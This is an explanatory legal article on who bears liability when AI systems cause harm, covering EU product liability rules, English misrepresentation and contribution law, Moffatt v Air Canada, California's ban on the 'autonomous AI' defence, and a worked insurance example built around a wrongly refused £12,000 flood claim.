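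The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used only for work, and loss of data that isn't used professionally. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, discrimination or breaches of privacy, so it wouldn't help our customer recover her £12,000. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) likewise says that companies selling AI agents under their own brand will be strictly liable for injuries but not for lost money.

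People with financial losses therefore depend mainly on contract and national fault rules. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that by October 2026 politicians were again discussing the gap left by the Commission's withdrawn directive on AI liability. But the centrist groups in the European Parliament disagreed about reviving the rules, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

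Strict product liability in Great Britain very probably excludes pure software. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, announced a review of this question in July 2025, according to A&O Shearman. In the United States, commercial sellers are strictly liable for injuries from products with defective designs, manufacturing or accompanying information, according to *Insuring emerging risks* (2025). American courts disagree about when software alone counts as a product.

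### When a deployer becomes a manufacturer

A deployer can be a manufacturer under the EU directive even if it regards itself as a customer of the AI industry.

| What the deployer does | Is it a manufacturer? |
|---|---|
| Uses a supplier's system unchanged, under the supplier's name | No |
| Puts its own name or trademark on the system and so presents itself as the maker | Yes |
| Builds a system for its own use, or has one built | Yes |
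| Substantially modifies a system outside the original maker's control, then sells it or puts it into service | Yes, unless the damage relates to a part it didn't affect |

EU or national safety rules may define a substantial modification. If they don't, a change is substantial only if it alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the maker did not foresee in its initial risk assessment. The change must also create a new hazard, change the nature of the hazard or increase the risk.

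A clinic that retrains a general writing assistant to recommend insulin doses has probably become a manufacturer, because the software has a new purpose and can now cause an overdose. Changing only the assistant's greeting would not make the clinic a manufacturer. It is harder to classify a clinic that leaves the model unchanged but writes a long prompt telling it to recommend doses, because the directive has no specific rule on prompts.

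Checking more outputs doesn't remove a manufacturer's liability for defects. A hospital that builds its own diagnostic tool is the tool's manufacturer even if two doctors confirm every result. Their checks may prevent many injuries, but they don't give the hospital a defence if a defect still injures a patient.

### Employees who misuse AI

An employer can be vicariously liable for an employee who misuses AI, but not for the software itself, because software isn't a legal person. The employee's conduct must be closely connected with her job. Suppose a case handler puts a customer's question into a chatbot that the firm has banned, and sends the customer the chatbot's wrong answer. The firm would probably still be liable, because the case handler was doing her job, although in a forbidden way. But in *WM Morrison Supermarkets v Various Claimants* (2020), the Supreme Court held that a supermarket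 was not vicariously liable for an employee who published colleagues' payroll data out of a grudge. A case handler who used the firm's AI to spread lies about a neighbour would probably also be acting for herself.

Good management is no defence to vicarious liability. If a trained reviewer with plenty of time carelessly approves a dangerous recommendation, her employer is still liable for her mistake.

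*Insuring emerging risks* suggests that American courts could plausibly extend employers' liability for their employees' acts to AI agents that act for a designer or user. A claimant would then not need to show that a human had been careless. The courts would first need a standard for deciding when an agent had behaved wrongly, such as whether a reasonable employee would have done the same.

### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

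The Air Canada chatbot case was decided on negligence, though it is sometimes cited as proof that companies are automatically liable for what their chatbots tell customers. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt needed to fly to Toronto after a grandmother's death. The airline's chatbot replied that a passenger who had already travelled could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page with the opposite rule, and Air Canada refused the refund.

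In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. He then applied the ordinary test for negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, a false or misleading statement, carelessness, reasonable reliance and a resulting loss.

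Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The airline had not told him what kind of system the chatbot was, and could not explain why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. He awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

A company with records of regular tests and corrections might therefore have a defence that Air Canada did not raise. The tribunal didn't say how much testing would have been enough. The decision came from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, so it doesn't bind courts in England or the United States.

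### Misrepresentation and deceit in England

According to Slaughter and May, the UKJT thinks the negligence inquiry should focus on careless decisions about design, testing and deployment when a company is responsible for a chatbot's false statement. A company is less likely to count as the maker of a chatbot's answers if it clearly labels them as AI-generated and unreviewed, but A&O Shearman warn that the company may still imply something about how well it tested the system.

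Two English statutes can help a customer who bought something because of a false statement. Under one of them, the Misrepresentation Act 1967, she doesn't have to prove that the seller was careless. The seller must prove that it believed the statement and had reasonable grounds to. If nobody read what the chatbot wrote, it is hard for the seller to show that anyone believed it. An employee who checked the answer against the price list before it went out could provide that evidence.

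Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, a trader's statement about a service can become a term of the contract if a consumer takes it into account when deciding to buy. The trader must then honour the statement, even if it tested the chatbot carefully. An English customer in a position like Moffatt's might therefore have a stronger claim in contract than in negligence.

Deceit is harder to prove because somebody must have known that a statement was false, or been reckless about its truth, and intended the recipient to act on it. According to A&O Shearman, nobody needs to have reviewed the particular output if people were sufficiently involved in setting the system's parameters or objectives or in deploying it. A manager who instructs a chatbot to tell every customer that an item is in stock, without caring whether it is, could commit deceit without seeing the messages. Review can also establish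 knowledge, as when an employee notices that an AI-drafted letter is false and sends it anyway.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

In California, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", in the wording reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. The rule comes from the bill AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46* (2025).

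A defendant can still offer evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of any other person or company. For example, a Californian insurer that wrongly refused a claim could not argue that nobody was responsible because the model made the decision, but it could argue that the developer had concealed a fault in the model or that the refusal didn't cause the customer's loss.

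Mondaq's *California eliminates the autonomous AI defense* calls the ban on that defense "narrow but targeted". The ban doesn't create strict liability, because a claimant who sues for negligence must still prove negligence. It may also be hard to enforce. A defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable because nobody could have predicted the model's behaviour, and the evidence for this may be much the same as for the banned argument that the AI acted autonomously.

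English law may reach a similar result without a statute. Mandagere reports that the UKJT compares an autonomous AI to a child, whose limited independence usually doesn't break the chain of causation between a careless adult and the harm.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes people who are blamed when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the human's role protects the technology's reputation at the expense of its nearest operator. Her examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009.

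A fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 closely resembles human supervision of AI outputs. An Uber test car, driving itself, killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road. The safety driver had been looking at her phone. Federal investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about their tendency to trust the automation. Prosecutors did not charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

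Uber, however, settled with members of Herzberg's family. The person blamed is often not the one who pays, because claimants prefer to sue an employer that can pay. Under *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), an English employer can in principle recover the damages from the careless employee, but British insurers long ago agreed not to use that right except in cases of collusion or deliberate misconduct. A reviewer is therefore more likely to lose her job or professional licence than to pay the victim.

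The argument for naming a reviewer anyway is that victims need someone to hold accountable. A reviewer can explain in court what she saw and why she approved the output. If she was careless, the victim can hold her employer vicariously liable, instead of searching for carelessness among unknown engineers and managers. Botero Arcila (2023), in *AI Liability in Europe*, asks who should pay when an AI hiring tool discriminates under the supervision of a human-resources professional. A victim would probably want that professional among the possible defendants.

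This argument is good when the reviewer has enough time, information and authority to stop a mistake. It is weak for nominal review, where the person who takes the blame could not realistically have prevented the harm. Naming the manager who set the reviewer's workload would give victims someone more suitable to question. UK financial regulation similarly requires firms to make named senior managers responsible for particular parts of the business.

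### Autonomy and the developer's share

Pinsent Masons read the UKJT's statement as meaning that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable. That makes sense if autonomy leaves the deployer with fewer chances to catch an error. But the statement refers to the "developer and/or deployer", so a deployer that lets an agent act without human input can't assume that the developer will bear the liability. A&O Shearman also report the UKJT's concern that, at higher levels of autonomy, courts may struggle to hold AI providers liable unless the law develops.

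A developer's liability also depends on how specialised its product is. A company that makes a tool for reading scans may owe patients a duty if it knew, or should have known, that errors were likely, harmful and hard for radiologists to detect. A company that makes a general-purpose model is less likely to owe one for a use it could not foresee.

The UKJT cites the Canadian case *Hollis v Dow Corning* (1995), in which a breast implant ruptured and the manufacturer had not adequately warned surgeons of the risk. The Supreme Court of Canada held that the patient did not have to prove that her surgeon would have passed on a proper warning. On similar reasoning, an AI developer that concealed a known weakness could not easily escape liability by arguing that reviewers would have ignored a warning.

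For self-driving cars, Parliament has moved responsibility away from the human. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driving seat isn't criminally liable for how the car drives itself, according to a policy brief by the think tank interface. A 2018 Act makes the car's insurer compensate victims, so they don't have to work out whether the software or its supervisor failed. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible.

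In the United States, the proposed SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, but it was still a discussion draft in early December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. Two Senate bills introduced in 2025 would have nearly opposite effects, and neither is law. The AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers over defects. The RISE Act would shield developers from many claims when a professional, such as a doctor, uses their AI, provided the developers publish specified information about it. The doctor would remain answerable for her own work, so the RISE Act could put more professionals in Elish's crumple zone.

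### Contribution and contributory negligence

When two organisations are liable for the same harm, the victim can usually recover full damages from either one. The organisation that pays can then claim a contribution from the other. Under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, an English court divides the cost according to what is just and equitable, given each party's responsibility for the harm.

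Suppose a missed cancer costs a patient £200,000, and both the NHS Trust and the developer are liable. If the court puts 60% of the responsibility on the developer, the Trust pays the patient £200,000 and recovers £120,000 from the developer. If the Trust had given its radiologists only ten seconds per scan, the court might put just 30% on the developer, and the Trust would recover £60,000. The patient receives £200,000 either way, but the poor supervision costs the Trust another £60,000. If the developer is insolvent, the Trust bears the full £200,000.

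The EU directive also lets an injured person claim the full amount from any liable manufacturer, and no contract can limit that right. Manufacturers can still make some agreements among themselves. For example, one that builds a small company's software into its product may agree not to seek reimbursement from that company.

A victim's contributory negligence can reduce her damages. Mishcon de Reya give the UKJT's example of a driver who follows an AI's route despite knowing that it has serious hazards another route would avoid. If our patient had ignored two letters asking her to return for another scan, a court might reduce her damages by 10%, to £180,000. The radiologist's carelessness would not reduce them, because the patient isn't responsible for the hospital's staff.

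Poor checking can count against a deployer that sues. If our firm sues its developer for negligence, the developer can point to the case handler who approved 500 letters without reading them. English courts don't allow this defence against a claim for breach of a strict contractual promise, as the Court of Appeal held in *Barclays Bank v Fairclough Building* (1995). A deployer is therefore better off with a strict promise about the system's performance than with a promise that the developer will take reasonable care.

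### Contract terms and insurance

A developer can protect itself with a contract term that requires the deployer to have a competent person review every output. If the deployer doesn't, the developer can argue that the deployer broke the contract and caused its own loss. The term doesn't bind the deployer's customers, who never agreed to it. English law also limits unfair terms, and a business can't exclude liability for death or injury that its negligence causes.

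Large companies can often make the other party bear losses. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan leaves the client to bear losses from an AI agent. A&O Shearman describes companies in the middle of the supply chain as "squeezed" because they may be liable to customers for more than they can recover from the underlying model's developer.

A deployer can also pass the loss to an insurer, but the insurer will ask how the deployer supervises its system. Under the Insurance Act 2015, a business must describe its risks fairly when it buys cover. If it carelessly misdescribes them, and the insurer would have charged more had it known the truth, the insurer can reduce its payment in proportion. A firm that paid £20,000 for a policy that should have cost £25,000 would receive 80% of its claim. If the firm misled the insurer deliberately or recklessly, the insurer can refuse to pay anything.

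A firm takes a risk if it tells its insurer that staff check every letter when the check is only nominal. The statement may be literally true, but an insurer would reasonably take it to mean that somebody reads every letter.

### One hurried approval

The customer's £12,000 flood claim shows how these rules work together. The AI drafts a refusal based on an exclusion that doesn't apply. A case handler with less than three hours a day to review 500 letters approves it after twenty seconds. The customer borrows money for repairs and pays £1,800 in interest before the firm corrects the mistake.

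The firm owes her the £12,000 under the policy. It probably owes her the £1,800 too, since a misread exclusion is a poor reason for disputing a claim. She has little reason to sue the case handler, and to win she would have to show that this employee had personally assumed responsibility for her finances.

Her claim against the developer is also weak. She has no contract with it, her loss is purely financial, and she has probably never heard of it. Because the developer isn't liable to her, the firm can't use the 1978 Act to claim a contribution and must rely on its own contract with the developer.

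Suppose the contract promises 99% accuracy. The system gets 9,900 of the month's 10,000 letters right, so the developer has kept that promise even if all 100 errors are wrongly refused flood claims. The firm would need to rely on another term, such as a promise to report known faults. If the developer had known about this fault for months and not reported it, the firm could claim the extra losses that a warning would have prevented, but not the £12,000, which it owed the customer anyway. The developer would reply that the contract required a competent review of every refusal, and that a twenty-second review was not competent.

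If all 100 customers lost £1,800 each, the extra losses come to £180,000. Assume the firm wins against the developer, but the contract caps damages at £50,000. The firm's liability insurer pays only 80% of the remaining £130,000 because the firm had carelessly overstated its checking.

| Party | Share of the £180,000 |
|---|---|
| Customers | £0, once the firm has paid them |
| Case handler | £0 |
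| Developer | £50,000 |
| Insurer | £104,000 |
| Firm | £26,000 |

If the developer had won on the review term, the insurer's share would have risen to £144,000 and the firm's to £36,000. The case handler would still pay nothing, but the firm might dismiss her. Her replacement would probably approve the same letters unless the firm also reduced the workload.
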